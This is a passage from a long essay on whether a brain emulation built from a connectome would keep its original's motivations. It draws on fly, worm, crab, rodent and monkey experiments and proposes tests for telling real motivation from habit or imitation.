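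Switching on the sugar sensors had a bigger effect in hungry flies, as did switching on either of two types of neuron at the next stage, G2N-1 and Clavicle. For every other type tested, including MN9, hunger made no difference. A model could therefore have every synapse in this circuit right and still never be hungry if its builders left out hunger's effect on those few types of neuron.

Hunger changes much more than a fly's sensitivity to sugar. Lin, Senapati and Tsao (2019), in *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila*, review more than a dozen chemical signals of hunger and fullness. Some of them change what the fly wants to eat. Well-fed flies normally prefer sugar to yeast, which is rich in protein, but they switch to yeast when researchers increase the activity of neurons that release a peptide called AstA. Other signals determine whether the fly acts on what it has learned.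 Hungry flies can learn to associate an odor with sugar, but they later follow the odor only when they are hungry. Stimulating the neurons that release neuropeptide F (NPF), of which the adult brain has about 30, makes well-fed flies follow it too. If a copy of a well-fed fly's brain had no working version of those neurons, it could contain the memory and never act on it.

Many of these signals depend on organs outside the brain. In larvae, a tissue called the fat body, which acts as both liver and fat store, releases a hormone when the animal is well fed. This hormone causes brain cells to release insulin-like peptides, which reduce the drive to eat. A copy of the brain alone would lack a fat body, so its builders would have to simulate one or supply the signals some other way. Newer maps include more of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new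 ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map that links the fly's neurons to the muscles and organs they control. But hormones that circulate in the blood don't appear as connections on such a map.

Courtship works similarly. *Dopaminergic Circuitry Underlying Mating Drive* (Zhang, Rogulja and Crickmore, 2016) found that each mating temporarily reduces a male fly's drive to court, and that the effect builds up over several matings. The activity of a small group of dopamine neurons falls with the drive. Harvard Medical School reports that the researchers could accurately predict how many times a fly had mated from those neurons' activity. The dopamine acts on neurons called P1, which combine the sight, smell and other signs of a female and can trigger courtship. With less dopamine, the same female is less likely to activate them.

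Artificially activating P1 neurons has less effect in a male fly that is sated from mating. *A neural circuit for context-dependent multimodal signaling in Drosophila* (2025) found that such males were less likely to keep singing and vibrating after activation. It is therefore risky to test a model by activating a neuron and comparing the result with a single recording from a live fly, since the model could fail the test because that fly had recently mated.

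NPF, a peptide that promotes feeding, also affects courtship. *Neuropeptide F regulates courtship in Drosophila through a male-specific neuronal circuit* (2019) describes a group of NPF neurons that suppress courtship after mating. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* (2022), a review, describes NPF neurons in another circuit that help sustain the drive to court. We therefore cannot tell which drive a neuron affects, or whether it increases or reduces that drive, just from knowing that it releases NPF.

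According to the review, the drive comes back as neurons in this second circuit gradually become easier to excite again. CREB2, a protein that regulates gene activity, controls this recovery. So a male fly's recent history affects what he wants partly through the state of individual cells, and two males with identical connectomes could differ in this respect.

### The same rhythm from different circuits

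One circuit can produce several behaviors, and different circuits can produce the same behavior. Much of the evidence for this comes from Eve Marder's laboratory, which studies the small group of neurons that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire in a repeating sequence.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated about 20 million versions of this circuit. All of them used the same diagram of three model neurons and seven synapses, but each had a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. About a fifth produced something like the right sequence. About 450,000, or 2.2 percent of the total, also had timing within the range measured in real lobsters. These circuits differed widely, and a synapse that was strong in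 one could be weak in another.

Later models support this. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) examined a set of model circuits whose neurons all started and stopped firing in the same order. Seven of the circuits' 15 parameters still varied across more than 94 percent of the range the researchers had allowed.

Real neural circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can behave differently under stress. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, warmed the circuits of crabs that had lived for weeks in colder or warmer water. From 11 to 23°C, the relative timing of the neurons was much the same regardless of which water the crabs had lived in. Above 23°C, circuits from the cold-water crabs became less regular than the others and differed more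 from animal to animal. At extreme temperatures the rhythm broke down, but it recovered when the circuits returned to a normal temperature.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each cycle of a rhythm consists of a fast-warming step and a slow-warming step. Ten degrees of warming makes the first step four times as fast and the second twice as fast. In circuit A, the first step takes 0.8 seconds and the second 0.2. In circuit B, it is the other way around. Both have a cycle of exactly one second when cold. When warm, their cycles last

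$$\frac{0.8}{4} + \frac{0.2}{2} = 0.3 \text{ seconds} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2}{4} + \frac{0.8}{2} = 0.45 \text{ seconds}.$$

Cycle length would not have distinguished them in the cold, no matter how much was recorded. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) calls such hidden differences "cryptic" and notes that disturbing a circuit can reveal them.

The same thing can happen with hunger. Suppose a neuron's response to sugar is

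$$r = s(1 + kH),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the sugar, $H$ is hunger on a scale from 0 to 1, and $k$ is how much hunger amplifies the response. If every recording comes from well-fed flies, $H$ is always 0 and $r = s$, whatever the value of $k$. A model with $k = 0$ would match those recordings perfectly, but it would be a model of a fly that never gets hungry. Someone who checks a model only at baseline hasn't tested the part of it that makes the animal want things.

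For a copy of Ines, the baseline recordings might come from a quiet month in which everyone she loves is safe. Her worry about her brother would hardly show up in them, so a copy incapable of worry could still fit them well.

The crab results are also mildly encouraging. If hundreds of thousands of different circuits produce a normal rhythm, a copy probably doesn't need every synapse to have exactly the right strength, as long as it stays within the range that works in all the conditions that matter. The neurons' own electrical properties seem to need more care than the synapses, since *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that the rhythm tolerates changes to synapses better. Unfortunately, a connectome contains much more information about the synapses than about these electrical properties.

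### When a drug or a disease changes what someone wants

Some medical treatments change what people want without surgically altering the brain's wiring. In Parkinson's disease, neurons that make dopamine die, and movement becomes slow and stiff. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, including people who never had such problems before.

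Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for these four problems. They found at least one in 17.1 percent of the patients taking a dopamine agonist and in 6.9 percent of the others. They assessed patients at a single point in time and didn't assign the drugs at random, so part of the difference could come from which patients are prescribed them. But the difference is large, and the behavior often subsides when doctors reduce the dose or stop the drug.

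Case reports also describe increased sexual behavior in people taking other drugs that affect dopamine, such as methylphenidate (Ritalin). *Behavioral Modulation by Spontaneous Activity of Dopamine Neurons* (2017) cites several, but cautions that the link between the spontaneous activity of dopamine neurons and sexual drive in mammals is still unclear.

More than four-fifths of the patients on dopamine agonists had none of the four problems. People who seem similar before treatment can respond differently to the same drug, as the crabs' circuits did to heat. A faithful copy of a patient would have to respond as that patient does, so its dopamine receptors would need to be in the right places and have the right effects. A copy without a dopamine system could match the patient's response only by luck.

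These cases also show that people's motivation can change while the values they hold on reflection stay the same. Suppose Ines took a dopamine agonist and began to spend her brother's rent money on scratch cards. She might be horrified by this and still think, as firmly as ever, that her brother should come first. She could give the same answers on a moral questionnaire as before.

Some patients with frontotemporal dementia, which destroys neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes, lose their concern for others, often while their memory is still fairly good. They may ignore a partner's distress, make cruel remarks or steal. So a copy that remembers Ines's whole life might still not care about anyone in it. The disease destroys connections along with the cells, though, so these cases can't show that a person's wants can change while the wiring stays the same.

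In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked 248 relatives of patients how much the patients had changed and whether they still seemed like the same person. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease, or ALS, which mainly affects movement. Relatives were most likely to feel they had lost the person they knew when the patient's moral traits had changed. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for other changes. Frontotemporal dementia therefore damaged perceived identity the most, and ALS damaged it the least.

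This suggests that families would care a great deal about whether a copy had the original's values. But caring doesn't make them reliable judges of this, because they too can only infer motives from behavior.

### Would a connectome with cell types be enough?

Some researchers believe that a good enough map of the brain's wiring is all we would need to recreate a mind. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, traces this view to Sebastian Seung's book *Connectome* and to Sandberg and Bostrom's work on emulation. Part of the view's appeal is that an engineer could copy a brain without understanding how it works as a whole.

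Mandelbaum doubts that copying the connectome would be enough to preserve motivation. Serotonin, dopamine and neuropeptides don't appear in a connectome, and neither do hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs. Yet drugs that act on such chemicals can make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome. He also argues that a copy without motivation would be useless, since it would have no reason to do anything. He adds that if a copy needs details far below the level of the neuron, emulation loses its main advantage, because its builders would have to understand and record far more.

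I find this objection convincing against a bare wiring diagram, but much weaker against a connectome that also identifies each type of cell and the molecules it uses.

Neuromodulators come from neurons and other cells that researchers can find. A model of the worm that included the NSM neurons, the neurons that respond to PDF, their receptors and the effects of each chemical might switch between roaming and dwelling by itself. A copy also wouldn't have to preserve the exact amount of each chemical present when the brain was scanned. Ines is the same person before and after lunch, so her copy could start out hungry or full, as long as it had the machinery that makes her hungry and then full.

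Some of this machinery can be inferred from structure. In the fly's feeding circuit, Shiu and colleagues relied on software that uses electron microscope images to predict which transmitter a neuron releases. The worm's peptide map was inferred from cell types, and it has had some success, since most of the 53 neuron pairs that Randi and colleagues identified as probably communicating without synapses make matching peptides and receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues describe expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses and lets researchers label particular molecules at the same time.

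Other details are harder to get.

| What motivation depends on | Example | Could a preserved brain supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which transmitter a neuron releases | Feeding neurons in the fly | Often, by prediction from images |
| Which peptides and receptors a neuron has | RID in the worm | Partly, from molecular labels or from data on the same type of cell |
| How strongly a chemical changes a neuron's response | The effect of hunger on Clavicle | Not yet; it takes experiments on living neurons |
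| How easily a neuron fires after recent events | A male fly's recovery after mating | Perhaps, if the right molecules can be labeled |
| Signals from the rest of the body | Hormones from the fat body | No; builders would have to add them |

The most serious gap is in the third row. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem and note that most connectomes lack the molecular labels that would help. Two copies of Ines could have the same neurons, synapses and receptors but differ in how strongly stress hormones affect the cells involved in worry, and that difference could determine whether each copy pays the rent.

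Filling the gaps with data from other individuals is risky too. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* (2025) compared closely related worms whose neurons correspond one to one. The neurons that make a given peptide often differed between species, and the neurons that make a given receptor differed even more. For example, a neuron called ASK makes the peptide NLP-3 in *C. elegans* but not in the other species. Differences between people may be smaller than these differences between species. But differences of this kind could make Ines more generous than her neighbor, and filling the gaps from a standard catalog of human cell types would erase them.

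In the worm and fly, the details known to change wants are mostly properties of whole cells: which chemicals they release, which receptors they carry and how easily they fire. This evidence doesn't support the opposite extreme either, that a copy would have to reproduce a brain molecule by molecule. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle which details are needed. They recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then testing which of those data a model needs. For motivation, that comparison has to include both hungry and fed animals.

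## Which experiments can tell motivation from habit or imitation?

A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may press out of habit. Watching it press doesn't show which. Psychologists therefore change how much the rat values the food, without changing the lever, and see whether the pressing changes. Researchers could run the same kind of test on a brain-derived model and its original.

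### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food by making the rats ill after they ate it, and gave a control group an aversion to the other food. Then they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls.

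The control group had also been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Because the lever produced nothing in the final test, the rats couldn't have learned there that pressing it now led to something nasty. They must have learned separately that the lever brings this food and that this food is disgusting, then combined the two. Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation, and behavior that passes the test goal-directed.

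After enough training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse to eat. Psychologists call this a habit: the surroundings trigger the action regardless of what it brings. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit in a common procedure. In another, where a 30-second tone signaled when pressing would pay, rats were still goal-directed even after about 1,054 rewarded presses. Rats in that procedure formed a habit if every tone brought a reward, but not if only half of them did. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its reward becomes predictable.

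Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran a modern version with 27 mice, which pressed a lever for sips of a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the main phase of training, a press paid off only after a variable wait that averaged 30 seconds. Some mice had two days of this and others had seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes, either of the flavor it had worked for or of the other one. It then had ten minutes with the lever and no reward. The researchers calculated

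$$\text{devaluation index} = \frac{\text{presses when full of its own flavor}}{\text{total presses in both tests}}.$$

A mouse that pressed 20 times when full of the flavor it had worked for and 60 times when full of the other would score 0.25, while a mouse acting purely from habit would score about 0.5. The mice with two days of training pressed much less when full of the flavor they had worked for, but the mice with seven days showed no detectable difference. In a further test, the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the wait. The mice with more training pressed more and so received less of the drink.

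Silencing the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that habits depend on, also reversed the habit. Mice with seven days of training became sensitive to the value of the drink again. Apparently, they still knew what the lever produced even after the habit had formed.

A copy should therefore fail this test wherever its original does. If a mouse keeps pressing out of habit after the drink loses its appeal, a copy that stops is a worse copy. Silencing the same region in the model should then make it stop too.

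Ines could face a version of this test if the food bank announced that it had more food than it could hand out. She might cancel her monthly donation that afternoon, or leave it running for a year because she never thinks about it. Her bank statements from before the announcement would look the same either way.

The method works less well on people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, had 107 students press keys for two outcomes that both earned money, then told them that one would now lose money. Of the students, 71 clearly cut back on the losing key and 36 changed less. Many who kept pressing may have still wanted the outcome, rather than acting from habit. The 36 rated the outcome that now lost money as more pleasant than the others did, and across all the students, the more the outcome had lost its appeal, the more their pressing changed,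 with a correlation of 0.32. Students with three days of training also behaved no more habitually than students with one. Some students had misunderstood the instructions.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with the other standard test, in which pressing prevents the reward. Before running the food bank test, researchers would have to check that Ines and her copy both believed the announcement and thought it made the donation less useful.

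### A craving the rats had never had

Outcome devaluation removes a want, but *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment that created a new one. The researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. When one lever slid out of the wall with its own sound, the rat got a squirt of 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall while it was out.

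After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of a sodium shortage, a state that laboratory rats almost never experience. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't rise, and they continued to ignore the third one.

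At that point the rats had only ever found such strong salt disgusting. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, the lever partly repelled them again, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution in between. So experience of the new value can't explain either change. The rats must have combined a memory linking the lever to saltiness with a current signal that they needed salt.

Robinson and Berridge describe this with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. For a cue that its outcome follows at once, it simplifies to

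$$V = r + \log \kappa,$$

where $V$ is how attractive the cue is now, $r$ is the value the animal learned, and $\kappa$ represents the state of its body and brain. In the state the rat trained in, $\kappa = 1$, so $\log \kappa = 0$ and the learned value stands. Suppose the learned value of the salt lever is −2. If sodium depletion raises $\kappa$ to 20, then $\log \kappa \approx 3$ and the lever's value becomes about +1. The $\kappa$ in question has to be specific to salt, because the sugar lever became no more attractive.

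This result can distinguish between models that a devaluation test might not. An imitator trained on every recorded encounter between these rats and the salt lever would predict retreat, because all of its data show retreat. If a brain-derived model built without any data from salt-deprived rats predicted approach, it would have to contain something that functions as $\kappa$ does.

But the equation also predicts approach, and it contains no data from any rat's brain. The model in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which represents the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in selecting actions, makes the same prediction. The designers of both knew how salt-deprived rats behave and wrote them to match. A language model trained on a description of the experiment could also give the right answer. A correct prediction is evidence for the copied brain data only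 if the answer didn't come from another source.

The rats' craving also didn't show up in every kind of behavior. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which newly salt-deprived rats didn't work harder for salt until they had tasted it again while deprived, although in other studies deprivation increased lever pressing without this step. They suggest that the result depends on whether there is a distinctive cue. A copy of such a rat would need to approach the cue at once. If the original didn't work harder for salt until it had tasted it again while deprived, the copy would need to do the same.

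### How much will an animal pay?

Approaching a lever shows that an animal wants something, but not how badly. Researchers can measure that with a progressive-ratio test, in which each reward requires more presses than the last, perhaps 1, then 2, then 4, then 8. They record where the animal gives up. A hungry rat might stop at 64 presses and a well-fed one at 8. The stopping point also depends on how tiring the animal finds the work, so a weak rat could stop early even if it wants the reward badly.

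Offering a choice between two rewards that take the same effort avoids that problem. If a monkey chooses equally often between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey. This exchange rate changes with the animal's state. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys chose between bundles that each contained two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, their choices showed that the two rewards were losing value at different rates.

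A fly that has gone without protein for several days also shifts its preference from sugar toward yeast. Testers could measure the strength of this preference by adding a bitter substance to the yeast and finding how much the fly tolerates before it returns to sugar. A model of the fly should tolerate about the same amount of bitterness, and should stop tolerating it once fed enough protein.

In Ines's case too, it would matter how much she and her copy would each give up. Both might say they would help her brother, but she might give up a year's savings for him and the copy only a week's wages.

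### Changing the value signal itself

Researchers can also use exchange rates to look for value signals in the brain. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded neurons in an area just above the eyes while monkeys chose between juices. They worked out the values from the monkey's own choices. An account of this research by Washington University in St. Louis describes three groups of cells: one tracks the value of an individual offer, another the value of the chosen juice, and the third which juice was chosen. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues later found that the activity of neurons in this area tracked the change in value as monkeys became sated.

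These are correlations, and a signal could follow value without influencing the choice. The stimulation experiments that addressed this relied on a property of the cells that track offers. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, their firing rises linearly with the value on offer, with a shallower slope when the range of values available at the time is wider.

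Suppose juice A comes in amounts worth 0 to 10 units and juice B in amounts worth 0 to 4, and each juice's cells go from 0 to 20 spikes per second over that juice's range of values. An extra unit of value then adds 2 spikes per second for A and 5 for B. A small electric current that adds 5 spikes per second to both groups of cells should therefore act like raising A's value by 2.5 units and B's by only 1. A monkey that was undecided between the two should start choosing A.

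In 2020, researchers reported this pattern in two rhesus monkeys. In 96 sessions at 50 microamps, stimulation tended to push choices toward the juice with the wider range of values. In 33 pairs of consecutive sessions, the researchers kept the juices and electrode position the same and changed only the amounts on offer. The bias tended to shift with the ranges, which makes it unlikely that the current just made the monkeys fall back on a favorite juice. Currents of 100 microamps or more instead made choices more erratic.

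Testers could run a similar experiment on a model by stimulating matching neurons in the animal and the model, then comparing the direction and size of the resulting shifts. This test can't be run on a behavioral imitator because it has no such neurons.

The evidence from rodents is less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats' choices between rewards stayed the same (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*). They had earlier found the same for the outer part. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) silenced an outer part of this cortex in mice, and the relative values the mice placed on different juices began to change erratically (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*). Differences in species or task could explain the conflict.

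Silencing the middle part did disrupt the rats' behavior in a progressive-ratio test. Working for a reward and choosing between rewards therefore depend on at least partly different circuits, so a model could reproduce only one of them correctly. Testers would need to test both, and to confirm what each intervention does in the living animal before expecting the same effect in a model.

### A protocol for a model and its original

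The following protocol combines the animal experiments above with the controls modelers already use. Nobody appears to have run it on a brain-derived model.

1. The modelers finish the model, stop changing it, and deposit written predictions for every test, including the size of each effect.
2. Researchers make the same change to the animal and the model, such as withholding protein or activating particular neurons.
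3. They measure the first response to a cue or a choice, before either has a chance to learn from the result.
4. They put control models through the same tests.
5. They check whether each model matches its own original better than it matches other individuals.

Predictions should be written down and deposited before the test, because a model with many adjustable numbers can usually reproduce a result its builders already know. They should include tests where no change is expected, like the sugar lever in the salt experiment. Otherwise a model that worked harder for every reward when deprived would pass.

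Depriving a model of protein is harder than depriving a fly. If the modelers add a hunger setting and decide what it changes, the test mostly measures their knowledge of hungry flies. It is better to change the signals the body would send, such as the level of amino acids in the blood, and let the model's own receptors and neurons determine the response. The fly simulations built so far have no components that would respond to these signals.

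The controls should include a model with shuffled wiring, fitted the same way as the real one, and an imitator trained on the animal's past behavior. A copy of the model with its internal states held constant, which amounts to fixing $\kappa$ at 1, would show whether those states produced the change.

The closest published test is probably the screen in which Shiu's team activated neurons in their fly model and in live flies. The screen didn't vary hunger, and the model's wiring came from a different fly. Lueckmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sourmpis and colleagues, which found that models with biological constraints performed better than generic networks when researchers perturbed neurons with light. Lueckmann's team recommends such perturbations as a main way to judge models. Zanichelli and colleagues also call for standard tests of how emulations respond to controlled perturbations,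 and say the field has no agreed criteria yet.

### Twenty flies and twenty models

Suppose researchers have twenty flies and a model built from each fly's brain. They offer every fly sugar and yeast, once when it is well fed and once after several days without protein. Yeast makes up 20 percent of the first fly's diet when it is well fed and 70 percent when it lacks protein, a shift of 50 points. For the second fly, yeast rises from 40 to 60 percent, a shift of 20 points.

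A model of the first fly might lack protein hunger and predict 21 percent on both occasions. If it were tested only on well-fed flies, it would look excellent, and it would resemble the first fly much more than the second. But its predicted shift is zero, so it doesn't capture the motivation. Testers should therefore score the changes between states as well as the behavior in each.

One number per fly won't distinguish twenty flies, so the testers profile each fly using several changes. These could include the shift toward yeast, the extra bitterness the fly will tolerate to get it, how quickly the shift reverses after a protein meal, and the effect of activating a particular group of neurons. The testers then check which of the twenty profiles is closest to each model's predictions.

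A model that guessed would pick its own fly one time in twenty, so twenty guessing models would get about one right between them. If the guesses are independent, the probability of four or more correct is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{20-k} \approx 0.016.$$

For three or more it is about 0.075. Four correct matches is therefore the smallest number that would pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

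The results might look like this. All of the numbers are invented.

| What the testers match to the flies' profiles | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| A second set of tests on the same flies | 12 of 20 |
| The brain-derived models | 9 of 20 |
| Imitators trained on each fly's behavior when well fed | 3 of 20 |
| The brain-derived models with shuffled wiring, fitted again | 2 of 20 |
| One generic fly model, used for every fly | 1 of 20 |

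The generic model would get exactly one match even if it predicted the average fly perfectly. It makes the same predictions every time, so it always picks the same fly and is right only when that fly is the one being tested. This is a good result for a model of the species, but it isn't evidence that the model captures an individual.

The first row shows how much the test could reveal. Flies vary from day to day, so even a fly's own second results identify it in only 12 cases. If that number had been 3, the flies would have been too alike, or the measurements too noisy, for a failure by the models to mean much.

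Nine matches is far above chance, but the comparison with the imitators matters more. Suppose both kinds of model identified the same two flies, the brain-derived models alone identified seven more, and the imitators alone identified one. If the two kinds were equally good, each of those eight flies would be equally likely to have been identified by either kind, and the probability that the brain-derived models would identify at least seven of them would be $9/256$, or about 0.035. With only twenty flies, this is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the brain data added something.

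A model can also be closer to its own fly than to the other nineteen but still behave very differently from all of them. So the testers would also need to report the size of its errors and compare it with the differences between the fly's own two sets of results.

Nobody could run this experiment today. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, down from $16,500 for the first worm connectome. At that rate, reconstructing the neurons of twenty fly brains would cost about $280 million, and those of twenty worms, with 302 neurons each, about $600,000. About ten worm connectomes from single animals already exist, but they come from both sexes and several stages of development. A worm experiment would need new animals whose behavior is recorded before the scan.

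### The original is dead by the time the model exists

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, so the order of the protocol has to change for a model of an individual. Researchers test the fly first and seal the results, then scan its brain. The modelers build the model without seeing the results, and they deposit their predictions before anyone compares the two.

That order prevents cheating but has two drawbacks. First, the tests change the animal, so the imaged brain comes from a fly that has already been deprived of protein. Similarly, a rat can have its first salt craving only once, so a model built afterward represents a rat that has already had one. Second, testers can't run new tests on the original. If the model did something odd in a situation they hadn't tried on the fly, they couldn't tell whether the fly would have done the same.

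These problems don't arise for a model of a species, because researchers can keep testing it against new animals. For individuals, the necessary data hardly exist. Datasets that combine the structure and activity of the same brain are exceptionally rare, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Many of the interventions would be unethical in people. No ethics committee would let researchers induce a sodium shortage in Ines with drugs, or put electrodes in her orbitofrontal cortex, to find out whether a future copy was accurate. They could use changes that happen anyway, such as missed meals, poor sleep and drugs her doctor prescribes. If she started a medicine that acts on dopamine, records of her choices before and after would be a useful test for the copy, although the illness being treated would be changing her too.

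Researchers could also give Ines and her copy new information, as in the food bank test. This is easy and harmless, and it bears directly on what she cares about. However, a language model with all her letters could work out how she would probably take the news. An imitator is therefore most likely to pass the tests that are easiest to carry out on Ines, and most of the tests it would fail require access to her brain.

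### Checking small pieces of tissue

Another approach is to verify the parts of a copy instead of the whole. *Faithful simulation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers how to instruct a powerful AI to scan a person and run a copy that isn't insane. In Yudkowsky's example, a tiny systematic error in how the copy models serotonin turns the person into a psychopath. Testing whole candidate brains until one behaved properly might mean creating millions of people and ending them seconds later. Yudkowsky prefers a standard that applies to single neurons, synapses and pieces of tissue up to about two cortical columns, which are small clusters of neurons running through the depth of the cortex. If every piece is accurate enough, the whole brain should be too.

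Testing small pieces of brain tissue would also avoid some of the limits on testing people. Surgeons sometimes remove living brain tissue to treat epilepsy, and researchers can keep it alive for a while in a dish. They could apply serotonin or dopamine to it and record how the neurons respond. They could then map the same piece and test whether a model of it responds in the same way. The recordings would also provide information that a preserved brain lacks, such as how strongly a chemical changes a cell's response.

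Yudkowsky points out a weakness in his own proposal. Errors that are harmless one by one can add up if they all point the same way. Take a neuron that sums 10,000 equal inputs. If each input is off by a typical 1 percent, some too strong and some too weak, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about

$$\frac{1\%}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.01\%.$$

If every input is 1 percent too strong, the total is also 1 percent too strong, which is a hundred times the error in the other case. Both cases would pass a check that accepts any synapse within 2 percent of its correct strength.

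Testers could catch this fault by averaging the errors across many synapses, since a consistent bias would stand out. But a bias confined to the synapses that respond to stress hormones could disappear in an average over the whole cortex, so testers would need a separate average for each type of cell and each chemical.

In a comment on the proposal, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests having a second AI, as capable as the one that built the model, try to distinguish the model from the real system by their inputs and outputs. The model would be adequate if the second AI found this hard. Christiano considers this a natural starting point and thinks a powerful enough system would probably notice any difference that mattered. He expects Yudkowsky to regard that as much too optimistic. For motivation, a lot would depend on which inputs the second AI could try. If it saw only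 well-fed animals, it couldn't detect that the model lacked hunger, however capable it was.

A piece of cortex in a dish can't show whether the parts work together to make someone want something. Hunger in the fly involves its fat body, several hormones and neurons in different parts of the brain, and no small sample contains all of them. Tests on tissue could establish that a model's neurons respond correctly to a hunger signal, but researchers would still need whole animals to find out whether the model produces that signal at the right time and then looks for food.

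## Would a copy that passes at first keep the same values?

A copy of Ines could pass every test on its first day and still come to want different things within a year. Ines's brain changes with everything that happens to her, and a working copy would change too. So its builders would have to get right both the starting state and the update rules, which determine how experience changes a brain's connections and responses. Testers can hardly check these rules on the first day, because almost nothing has happened to the copy yet.

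### What most models leave out

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, sorts the brain's activity and changes by how long they take.

| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds |
| A synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds |
| A synapse changes its lasting strength | Minutes to hours |
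| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks |

Neuroscientists understand the fast processes better than the slow ones. According to the memo, most demonstrations of brain emulation leave out everything below the first row. The connections in these models stay fixed, so the models can react but not learn. BAAIWorm, the simulated worm that crawls, is one example. Such a model would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer, according to the memo. If Ines's sister told such a copy of Ines that Ines gives to be thanked, the copy might take offense, but it couldn't think the remark over for a week and start giving anonymously.

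Fixed connections prevent drift, so the copy would care about the same people for as long as it ran. But it would also go on believing that the original's brother was about to be evicted, long after he had found work.

A copy meant to live or work for years has to learn, but researchers have little data on which to base its learning. Watching particular synapses change over days requires imaging them repeatedly in a living brain, and the methods that resolve every synapse destroy the tissue. Recordings of brain activity cover at most about a hundredth of a lifetime in every organism that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring their molecules after a set time. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be needed, but a million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

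### Wrong rules as a drug that never wears off

The memo argues that a copy with slightly wrong update rules would still think and talk coherently, but would diverge from the original, much as a person might change after taking a drug every day for years. Friends would recognize it, but it would learn differently, and its emotions and personality would have changed.

The evidence for this is that small molecular changes can have noticeable effects. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, make it harder to form memories, and so does a lack of sleep. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. Linssen and Koene explain that COMT breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain, and that researchers have linked a common variant of its gene to better working memory. By contrast, people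 who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The memo takes this as a sign that the fast processes tolerate errors better than the update rules do.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence doesn't separate fast processes from slow ones as clearly as the argument requires. A sedative calms someone within the hour, so it must affect how neurons respond immediately as well as how they change later. A copy with a comparable fault might fail on its first day. The ability to think and speak is also weak evidence about values, as the effects of frontotemporal dementia and dopamine agonists show.

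How far a copy drifts also depends on whether its errors add up or get corrected. Suppose a faulty rule reduces the copy's concern for Ines's brother by 0.1 percent of its original strength every day. If nothing opposes this, the loss grows by the same amount each day. If other processes in the brain undo 5 percent of the existing loss each day, then the loss $d$ follows

$$d_{n+1} = 0.95\,d_n + 0.1,$$

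and levels off at $0.1 / 0.05 = 2$ percent.

| Days since the copy started | Loss if errors add up | Loss if the brain corrects 5 percent a day |
|---|---|---|
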